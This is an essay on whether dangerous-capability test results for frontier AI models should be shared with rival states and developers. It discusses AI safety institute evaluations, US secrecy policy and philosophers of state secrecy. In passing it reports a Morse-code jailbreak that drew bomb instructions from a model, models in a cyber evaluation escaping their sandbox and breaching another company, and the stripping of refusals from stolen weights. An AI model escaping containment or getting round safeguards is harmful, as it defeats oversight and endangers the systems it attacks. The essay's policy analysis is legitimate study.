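# Whether governments and developers should share dangerous-capability test results with rivals

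## What a dangerous-capability test reveals and who sees the results

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Developers, the companies that train these models, test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Governments also run these tests, through bodies generally called AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The results help anyone who has to guard against the model. They may also help a rival, meaning a state or developer that competes with the holder of a result and could gain from learning it. Allies and the holder's own government do not count as rivals here. Whether the holder may withhold results from rivals or ought to share them depends a good deal on what the results contain.

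### What the test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, even if it would normally refuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment gives little help to a person with no centrifuges, but more to a state that already has nuclear engineers. A good test therefore specifies the harmful outcome and the actor, works out what that actor already has, and measures what the model adds.

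A model's score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out the most it can do. Testers place the model inside a program that lets it issue commands, read the results and try again. They give it the software a human expert would use, sometimes train it further on similar problems, and let it run for a long time, which they measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If they skimp on any of this, the model may score low on a task it could have done. A finding that a model can do something is therefore much firmer than a finding that it can't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

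Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that keep users from reaching a dangerous capability. Testers who switch them off learn what the model could do for someone who got round them or stole the model. Testers who leave them on learn what an ordinary or persistent user can get out of it. The two results can differ widely. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless chemistry questions to gauge knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, would have seemed equally risky from their chemistry scores alone, since both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o went along with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer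 than 15%.

A rival would also learn different things from the two kinds of number. It would learn what capabilities the developer has from the tests without safeguards, and what it could get from the developer's model just by asking from the compliance rate with safeguards on.

### A simulated network attack, in six layers

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an account of its tests on a new model from the American developer Anthropic. In the main test, the model had to take over a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack,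 which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control network, but this revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment because it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part. These results were soon out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the industrial control simulation.

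An evaluation result can be anything from a one-line finding to a log of everything the model did. This range can usefully be divided into six layers.

| Layer | What it holds in the network-attack test | In AISI's post? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | Whether the model could finish the attack at all | Yes |
| 2. Scores | 3 of 10 runs; 22 of 32 steps on average; progress by tokens spent | Yes |
| 3. Test tasks | The simulated network, its flaws, the 32 steps | Broad outline |
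| 4. Elicitation methods | Prompts, agent software, hacking tools, token budget | Token budget and little else |
| 5. Full records | Logs of each run, including the attacks that worked | No |
| 6. Weaknesses in safeguards | Ways to make the released model help with such an attack | No |

AISI referred readers of the post to a separate paper for a fuller description of the range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and that the model worked through a standard agent program with Kali Linux, a common collection of hacking tools. Some of the tasks and methods are therefore public in outline.

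A rival that is told only that a model has crossed a threshold still learns that the capability is achievable. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on such testing, pointed out that dangerous capabilities tend to accompany general ability, so a rival that hears of a high result may infer that it is falling behind. If the model is unreleased, the rival also gets advance notice of a product.

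Scores also show how far a model got and how much that cost. AISI charted the number of steps completed against the tokens spent, and the line for Mythos Preview was still rising at the 100-million-token limit. Outsiders drew a strategic lesson from this within about a week of the model's announcement. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relayed the writer Drew Breunig's interpretation that to secure a system, its owner must spend more tokens finding holes than attackers will spend exploiting them. A foreign intelligence service can use the same chart to plan its own spending. It can also see where the model failed, which is useful until the information goes out of date.

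A rival that has the test tasks can run the same test on its own models, as advocates of sharing want. It can also train its models on the tasks, after which a good score means little. In biology, the questions themselves may be hazardous. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, suggests that developers publish an example question but black out details such as the name of the virus.

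A rival can apply elicitation methods, which draw out a model's capabilities, to its own model and may gain an ability it did not have. From a test score, it would learn only about someone else's ability. *The Singapore Consensus* treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more of them could be sensitive to share. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted these methods published, but too many disagreed for a consensus, so the Forum suggests publishing only generalities, such as how many hours the testers worked.

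The full records of a test may contain material that an attacker could use directly. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and had then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Until someone fixes the flaw, an attacker could follow the log of a run like that to break in. The records of a biology test could likewise include a working laboratory protocol. Logs from "The Last Ones" are presumably less useful to a thief, since AISI built that network to be attacked, but they would still show how a strong model chains intrusions together.

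A weakness in a model's safeguards can be described in one sentence. One AI system reliably gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and nobody noticed until after its release. Anyone who learns of such a trick can use the developer's model to cause harm without building their own. Revealing the trick may do more damage than releasing a page of scores, so the layers are not numbered in order of danger. However, a developer can fix this kind of weakness, and the Frontier Model Forum would keep the details private until it does, or for a set period such as 12 months.

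### Who sees what

A developer can share its test results with its own government, the safety institutes of allied countries, competing developers, rival states, or the public. At present, some of these groups see much more of the results than others.

A government that runs the tests itself can see nearly everything. In the United States, this work falls to a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American developers were now giving the government early access, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft,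 and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the testing could take place in classified settings.

Very little of this is now made public. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while it continued testing internally. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre was still not publishing its research and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details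 under wraps*, that even the government's framework for voluntary testing is undisclosed.

Allied institutes depend on what developers and other institutes choose to share with them. The Mythos Preview test is an example of generous sharing, since a British body tested an American company's model and published the scores. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) puts detailed test methods and full results in a "gray area" even between friendly institutes. Sharing them builds trust among the institutes but may annoy developers, who can respond by giving testers less access. Each extra recipient also increases the risk of a leak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) raises the same concern about outside evaluators in general, and suggests that a company worried about security might give them only a high-level account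 of its internal tests.

Competing developers see whatever is public, and a few have tested one another's models. They would see more under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biology, which would include them in a trusted group that receives detailed methods, interpretation of results and most accounts of how an attack might unfold.

The public mostly learns of results from institutes' reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model. For years developers decided for themselves what went into a system card, and the level of detail varied. In mid-2025 Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had given actual scores for o1, while Anthropic had said only whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models exceeded set thresholds. Meta had written one vague sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported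 no safety evaluation of its R1 model.

Laws have since narrowed that freedom slightly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, comparable disclosures go straight to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU AI Office the framework they use to identify and manage severe risks. An American company that signs therefore reports to a foreign, though friendly, regulator.

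California also has a confidential channel. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used only inside the company, which may be their most advanced. The California Legislature removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same plan from 1 January 2027. The state has already opened the portal through which large developers must register, and current guidance calls for quarterly summaries of their internal-use assessments, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office that receives the summaries may share them with other authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The public gets a transparency report, which can be an ordinary system card. The developer may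 redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it justifies the redactions and keeps a record, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither state's report has to include test tasks, elicitation methods or logs; a summary of the assessment is enough.

These laws set up no channel to rival states and don't need one, because a rival government can read a system card as easily as anyone else. Beijing and every competitor can read whatever California requires a developer to publish. Rivals already learn when a model crosses a threshold, and quite often its scores, as a side effect of rules that legislators wrote for their own public.

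Which layers of the results a rival should get, if any, is still an open question, even for the layers it now gets by default. So is whether the decision should belong to the developer that owns the model, the institute that ran the test, the government that oversees the institute, or a legislature. Practice in 2026 is unsettled. In April a British institute published the attack scores of an American model, and by June White House officials had told the American institute not to publish anything similar.

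## When a democratic state may keep secrets

Rivals can read whatever a government publishes, so an official who wants to keep a result from Beijing usually has to keep it from American voters too. Even a record released to one person under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) can be online the same day.

Secrecy toward voters is harder to justify than secrecy toward a rival. A government need not explain its defenses to a rival state, but it acts in its citizens' name, and they can vote only on what they know about. A reason that justifies keeping a capability score from a foreign intelligence service may not justify keeping it from a hospital administrator in Ohio, who votes and has networks to protect. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when reasons for secrecy are good enough, and the American government has recently given them a hard case.

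### The secret parts of American model testing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3(a) directs several agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models meet the threshold. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3(b) adds a voluntary framework, which is not classified. Developers who join give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help the government choose those partners.

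Officials linked CAISI's halt to publication to this order, saying the centre was to stay silent while agencies carried it out, the Hindustan Times reported. The deadline for carrying out section 3 passed at the start of August, but the silence continued into November, when the centre also had no permanent leader, according to ABC News. In May, before the order, the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

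Forlini (2026) reported that officials had finished the AI pre-release review framework by early August and discussed it with selected companies in Washington, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under FOIA and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government answered with a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the agency's reasons for withholding it. The index listed 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government released none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

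| Withheld from the public | Ground for withholding |
|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark and threshold for covered models | Classified under the order |
| Text of the framework, 7 pages | National security (Exemption 1); a 2015 law on sharing cyber information (3); privileged internal communications (5) |
| Draft order that the government cites on legal authority, 7 pages | Privileged internal communications (5) |
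| 28 messages naming trusted partners, 46 pages | National security (1); the 2015 law (3); confidential business information (4) |
| CAISSI's assessments of models | None reported beyond carrying out the order |

The national security claim over the framework is odd because Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records. In August, a White House official seemed to imply that the framework was unclassified, telling reporters that the government had no duty to broadcast things just because they were unclassified. Protect Democracy relied on that remark in its lawsuit. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the text later.

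### Could the government announce the policy?

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in the appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not openly declare the rule behind it. If declaring a rule would defeat its purpose because everyone would then resist, Kant thought, the rule must threaten everyone with injustice. One of his examples is a ruler who promises to help another state but privately reserves the right to back out whenever it suits him. If he admitted this, nobody would rely on his promises.

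The test rules out too much if we apply it to single acts. The police cannot announce where they are sending undercover officers, and a finance ministry cannot announce next week's devaluation. The American legal philosopher David Luban, in "The Publicity Principle" (1996), therefore applies the test to policies. The police can say openly that they use undercover officers, and people can accept the practice without learning anyone's name. On this reading, officials may keep an act secret if they could openly defend the policy of keeping such acts secret.

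The secrecy of the classified benchmark is fairly easy to justify. The president announced the benchmark in a public order, and a developer that knew the test tasks could train a model on them. The framework is harder to justify because the government has in effect declared that it will review models and help pick who gets early access under rules and criteria it won't publish. Even so, the declaration did not defeat the policy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

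The framework also seems to pass Kant's publicity test, but that is only weak evidence that its rules are fair. Kant conceded that openness does not prove a rule just, since a ruler strong enough to ignore resistance has no need to hide anything. American developers have reason to cooperate with their government whether or not its rules are fair.

Citizens also cannot apply Luban's version of the test. The government could publicly defend giving early access to the companies that protect power grids and hospitals, but not to the president's friends. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) raises the possibility of favoritism but offers no proof. From outside, either policy would look like a secret list of partners, and citizens can't ask whether a rule would survive publicity until they know what the rule is. This matters less for the benchmark, because citizens can read in the order what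 the benchmark is for, what kind of ability it covers and who applies it.

### Publicity as a check on officials

In his *Essay on Political Tactics*, which he wrote around 1791 as advice on running a legislature, Jeremy Bentham argued that people in power are tempted to misuse it, that the temptation grows when nobody can see them, and that public scrutiny is the best remedy. He also argued that an assembly that works in the open hears from outsiders who know things its members don't. But he allowed secrecy where publicity would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people, or punish guilty ones too severely.

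Bentham's exception for enemies covers test tasks and attack logs well enough. It is much harder to see how an enemy would use a memo on which statute allows the White House to review AI models. But the exception has no clear limit, because a rival can learn something from almost any part of an evaluation result. If the officials who want secrecy also decide what would help an enemy, they can put nearly everything under the exception, and Bentham's main argument was that unwatched officials will be tempted to.

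The response to the July break-in at Hugging Face shows what outsiders can contribute. OpenAI and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that people working on the problem cannot tell whether the government's review looks for this kind of failure. If it doesn't, they are the people most likely to notice the omission.

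The American political theorist Dennis Thompson accepted both halves of Bentham's view and asked what to do when they conflict. His article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) starts from the premises that citizens can hold officials to account only for what they know about, and that some policies citizens would approve of cannot work if everyone knows about them. A democracy may therefore have to give up either the policy or some accountability, but Thompson described three ways to soften the conflict. Officials can disclose the policy later, disclose part of it, or keep its content secret while the public debates whether it should be secret.

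Delaying disclosure suits test scores because they soon go out of date, as AISI's scores for Claude Mythos Preview did. But citizens also lose out by waiting. Protect Democracy argues that each new release brings new reviews and decisions about access, so information about the process can be out of date within weeks. A delay also helps only if it ends, and three months after the deadline for carrying out the order, nobody had announced a date for lifting the halt at CAISSI.

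Partial disclosure would keep the benchmark secret and publish the procedure. People on the left and right both want this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy isn't asking for the benchmark or the thresholds either. The liberal Center for American Progress and the libertarian Americans for Prosperity both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has replied that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information. That is a reason to black out parts of a seven-page document rather than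 withhold all of it. The October letter claims that no part of any record can be separated out and released, which may be true, but the public can't check.

Thompson's last remedy is public debate about the secrecy itself. Congress could hold that debate and then specify in law which kinds of test results the government may withhold, for how long, and who may see them in the meantime. It has not done so for this framework. The usual objection to Thompson is that people may need the secret details to judge whether the secrecy is necessary. He admitted that officials might reveal too little for citizens to give valid consent. I don't think this rules out public debate about keeping AI test results secret, since people can sensibly discuss whether to publish attack logs without having read any.

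People can debate a secret only if they know it exists. "Deep Secrecy" (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, centres on this point. It calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding something, and deep if they do not suspect it. Most secrets lie somewhere between, depending on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Pozen regards deep secrets as the greater threat to democracy because people who do not suspect a secret cannot ask about it, sue over it or vote against those keeping it.

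The framework is a fairly shallow secret, because outsiders know roughly what is being withheld. Protect Democracy knew enough to name the kinds of record it wanted, and the index listed titles, dates and page counts. Reviews conducted under the framework could be much deeper secrets. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News. If the NSA found that a model had crossed the threshold, nobody outside the program would know to ask about the finding. Similarly, the public has no list of the assessments that CAISI has finished but not released.

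Pozen's distinction has limits as a guide to policy. A shallow secret can do a lot of harm, and officials may admit to one mainly to look open. The admission can also tip off a rival. If the government announced that it was withholding an assessment of one particular model, a foreign intelligence service would know which model to investigate. Announcing how many assessments it withheld in a year would reveal much less.

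### The argument from necessity

Officials who defend secrecy usually say that it is necessary. In *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), Dorota Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden University, examines two versions of this claim: that the state could not survive if its enemies learned certain things, and that it could not act effectively in full view. Both rest, in Mokrosinska's reconstruction, on the idea that citizens can govern themselves only through a state that survives and acts effectively, which makes survival and effectiveness democratic goods. The argument continues that sometimes only secrecy can secure these goods, and that losing some accountability is then the smaller loss, so the secrecy is legitimate. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, along these lines. Its leaders hid it from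 the public and hid its purpose from many of its workers, but Schoenfeld holds that self-preservation is a democracy's most basic task.

Mokrosinska thinks this revives reason of state, an early modern doctrine associated with Machiavelli, under which a ruler may set aside law and morality when the state's vital interests require it. Calling survival a democratic good doesn't remove the difficulty, because the argument still weighs good outcomes against accountability, which rests on citizens' equality and their right to govern themselves. Many philosophers treat such rights as constraints, which hold even when violating them would produce a better outcome.

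Most philosophers who believe in such constraints accept a compromise called threshold deontology. A constraint holds until keeping it would do enough harm, and beyond that point what is right depends on outcomes. Officials would owe citizens an account of what they do unless giving it would lead to, say, a successful attack on the power grid. Mokrosinska, drawing on Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon's work on torture, finds the compromise incoherent. She sees no explanation of why outcomes should determine what is right when the stakes are high if they do not when the stakes are low.

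Her first practical worry is that in politics the state sets the threshold, and it can cite each new threat as a reason to lower it. Her second is that writing an exception into a rule changes how people reason. An official whose rules permit torture in an emergency will start to consider it as an option, when it should never have come up.

To illustrate the first worry, she cites a case in which the British government vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes from March 2003 on the Iraq war, using a power meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, observed that the most significant Cabinet meetings would always look exceptional, so ministers could keep the minutes of all of them secret for 30 years.

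The June order seems to leave room for the same slide. Its opening section refers to enhancing both national security and "our global AI dominance". A country can survive losing its lead over competitors, even if that lead is well worth having, so the survival argument does not cover secrets that only protect the lead.

Mokrosinska allows some exceptions to disclosure. A secret that officials had no authority to keep may still be vindicated, by which she means that the community, looking back, does not regret it. This fits a real emergency better than a standing program. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy, and lifted its controls on 30 June. If there was a danger that could not wait for public debate, Americans might one day be glad that officials acted as they did,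 but they would first need to learn the reasons. Mokrosinska allows necessity to excuse only singular acts, so it could not excuse routine secrecy under the framework, which applies to one new model after another.

On her view, no rule can authorize a necessary secret, so officials must either disclose it or withhold it without authority and hope for forgiveness later. But democracies often write exceptions into law, and FOIA's exemptions at least give judges something to enforce. The comparison with torture also seems strained. Torture wrongs its victim whatever the circumstances, but it is far from clear that withholding the flaws in a simulated network wrongs anybody, since it would do so only if citizens had a right to all government information.

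### Authority without disclosure

In "The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy" (2018), Mokrosinska argues that the grounds for a right to know, human rights and democratic citizenship, also limit it. In "Why states have no right to privacy" (2018), she denies that states have a right to privacy but goes further in defending secrecy, deriving a right to it from democratic authority itself, with no appeal to necessity.

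The argument relies on what philosophers call the content-independence of authority. A citizen who thinks a new tax foolish still has to pay it, because the duty comes from the legislature's right to decide rather than the merits of the tax. If a decision can bind people whatever its content, its authority doesn't depend on their knowing that content, so a democratic state can keep some decisions secret and still act with authority. Mokrosinska contrasts this with the idea that a government has a right to privacy, as a person or a club might. Outsiders have no claim to oversee private matters, but a state secret remains subject to oversight.

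Accepting a secret decision is different from accepting a tax one disagrees with, because taxpayers can read the tax law, complain about it and vote out the people who passed it. Authority also has limits. A legislature's right to tax, for example, does not allow it to confiscate its critics' homes. Citizens can tell whether officials have stayed within such limits only if they know something about what was decided.

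This theory permits the most government secrecy, but the American framework still struggles to satisfy it. If a decision gets its authority from its source rather than its content, citizens need to know who made the decision and by what right. They know this about the benchmark, because the president publicly assigned the job to named agencies. But Protect Democracy says the government has identified no statute that authorizes the framework. The record that the government cites on legal authority is a draft order of 24 May, which it is also withholding. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law, and even someone who accepts Mokrosinska's argument for secrecy should agree with him.

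### Who could check on the public's behalf

Mokrosinska's argument relies on oversight, as nearly every defense of state secrecy does in practice. If the public cannot see a test result without a rival seeing it, perhaps a few trusted people can review it instead. The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that this solves the problem. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that anyone who judges whether officials are abusing secrecy must see the secrets and understand them. Judges tend to lack the expertise. Legislators depend on the executive for information and may have partisan reasons to attack or protect it. Overseers must also work in secret, so citizens cannot tell whether they are doing their job.

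Sagar ends up relying on leaks by officials who find evidence of wrongdoing, but he worries about those too, because a leaker may have selfish motives or not know all the facts. A careless leak about AI tests could itself be dangerous, since the full record of a run may contain a working attack. But imperfect oversight can still be useful, because officials will behave differently if they think there is a fair chance of discovery.

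Legislators with security clearances are the natural first choice to oversee state secrets. The NSA answers to the intelligence committees of Congress, which can demand briefings and cut budgets, but their oversight is limited when members cannot evaluate what they are told. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was briefed in secret on the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A legislator who received a log of a simulated network attack today would have the same trouble without cleared staff who understand the tests.

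Congress has so far mostly asked questions. In a July briefing, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service told members that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and suggested they consider whether to require testing by law. Members began asking about CAISSI's halt in August, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, though that site rewrites other outlets' stories and its account of the timing is muddled. Congress has some leverage because the order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which depends on legal protections for companies that share information. Those protections expire unless Congress renews them, and a senior official has acknowledged that the clearinghouse would be in trouble without them. Congress could demand to see the framework before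 it renews them again.

A judge in a FOIA case has the narrower power to read a disputed record in private and decide whether an exemption applies. A judge could ask several questions about the framework, starting with when and how a document that an official called unclassified became a national-security secret. Since the 1970s, American courts have also refused to let agencies use the exemption for internal deliberation to hide rules they have adopted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to hand over the records despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons.

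Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, however, and Mokrosinska cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who think courts are not competent to judge necessity. Their argument supports deference on the benchmark more than on the program's legal authority, since interpreting statutes is a judge's job. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would get only the framework's text and the names of some companies, which would not show whether the tests are any good. The order itself also gives nobody a right to sue over how officials apply it.

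The remaining option is inspectors general, who audit most large federal departments from within and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. An inspector general could hold the necessary clearances, hire people who know how to test models, and compare what the NSA found with what the government then did. But their independence is weak because presidents can remove them, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. CAISSI has the technical skill and is on paper an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), but its informal reporting to the White House weakens that independence.

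An inspector whom the president could not easily dismiss would answer some of Sagar's doubts, though not the doubt about who watches the inspector. The inspector could partly address that doubt by publishing whatever would be of little use to a rival, such as how many reviews took place each year, how many models crossed the threshold, and whether the government followed its own rules. Citizens would then know roughly how much was being withheld. The June order does not require anyone to report even this much to the public or to Congress.

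## The case for withholding results from rivals

Officials who withhold test results from voters usually justify it as a way to keep them from a rival. According to a one-page summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, one stated aim of the June 2026 executive order is to protect American technological advantages from foreign adversaries. A test result can help a rival in four ways. It can show which abilities are within reach, show a thief which model to steal, expose unrepaired weaknesses at home, and give away an advantage in cyber operations that lasts only while the other side is unprepared.

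### How a result can help a rival

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) sorted these risks partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable person needs. News that a fission bomb works, for example, makes it more likely that someone else will build one. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something people already know, which can save an attacker the work of searching through countless ways to do harm for the effective ones. These categories are useful for describing how sharing a result could do damage, but Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms against the benefits of information, so the categories don't settle whether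 to withhold it.

Test results can create an idea hazard by showing rivals that a capability is within reach. When AISI published its Mythos Preview results in April, other developers learned that a language model could carry out a network attack from start to finish. A laboratory considering whether to spend its computing budget on cyber skills then had much less risk of wasting the money.

The United States took a similar risk in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project, five days after bombing Hiroshima. The report deliberately left out a good deal, but Soviet managers still used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of engineers, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of atomic spying and its lessons for AI. They could also guess from its omissions which methods probably didn't work.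 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the secrets worth guarding were the most advanced technical ones. His critics thought even an outline would save the Soviets time, and the historian Michael Gordin concludes that the critics were closer to the truth.

A capability score reveals far less about method than the Smyth Report did, and developers already expect each new model to do more than the last. A rival therefore learns almost nothing from a score slightly above the trend, and the idea hazard is greatest when the result is a surprise.

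Sharing dangerous-capability test results with rivals creates an attention hazard because it can show a thief which model to steal. A foreign intelligence service already knows that the leading developers have models worth stealing, but it still has to choose among several companies and, within each, among released models, unreleased ones and half-trained versions. A list of the models that crossed a danger threshold would narrow the search. The thief would want the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw that copy. The institute was writing about open-weight models, which anyone may download, but a stolen model would be just as hard to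 control.

A theft could also get round other controls. The Western Allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, and the poor ore left to the Soviets would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and two spies had each given the Soviets the American design for a plutonium bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* compares uranium ore to computer chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow the training of large models, but someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train it.

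Secrecy about results gives only partial protection, because a spy can often identify the best target from how its owner behaves. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and about 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anyone could guess from this that the model was worth stealing, without seeing AISI's scores. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

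Withholding is easiest to defend when results would expose unrepaired weaknesses at home, which is a data hazard. Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that the makers have not yet fixed and may not know about. *Policy Pulse* reported that more than 99% of them were still unpatched when Anthropic disclosed the discovery. Records of the runs that found them would list ways into computers that hospitals and banks use. The AI systems a government relies on may also have weaknesses. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, note that states have strategic reasons to hide how they evaluate models for diplomatic and intelligence work, and that foreign counterparts could exploit vulnerabilities in those models.

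The same record can also give away an advantage in cyber operations, which is another data hazard. Washington and Beijing use much of the same software. A rival that obtains the log of a working attack may use it before Americans repair their machines, or repair its own machines before American agencies can break into them. A column in Semafor argued that the real use of the White House's review of new models is to give the government a head start on what is coming. The column added that this could be valuable for both attack and defense and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway."

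### What states hide and what they show

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long set out to explain when states hide a military capability and when they show it. They were interested in capabilities that depend on a weakness the adversary hasn't noticed. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a trick for disabling the enemy's missiles may stop working as soon as he learns of it. But the trick can't deter him if he doesn't know about it.

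On one account, whether a state reveals a capability depends on how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. A state will guard a capability most closely if it has no other way to do the job and the adversary could quickly fix the weakness. It can more safely reveal one that has substitutes and that the adversary would struggle to counter. The cases in between are harder to predict.

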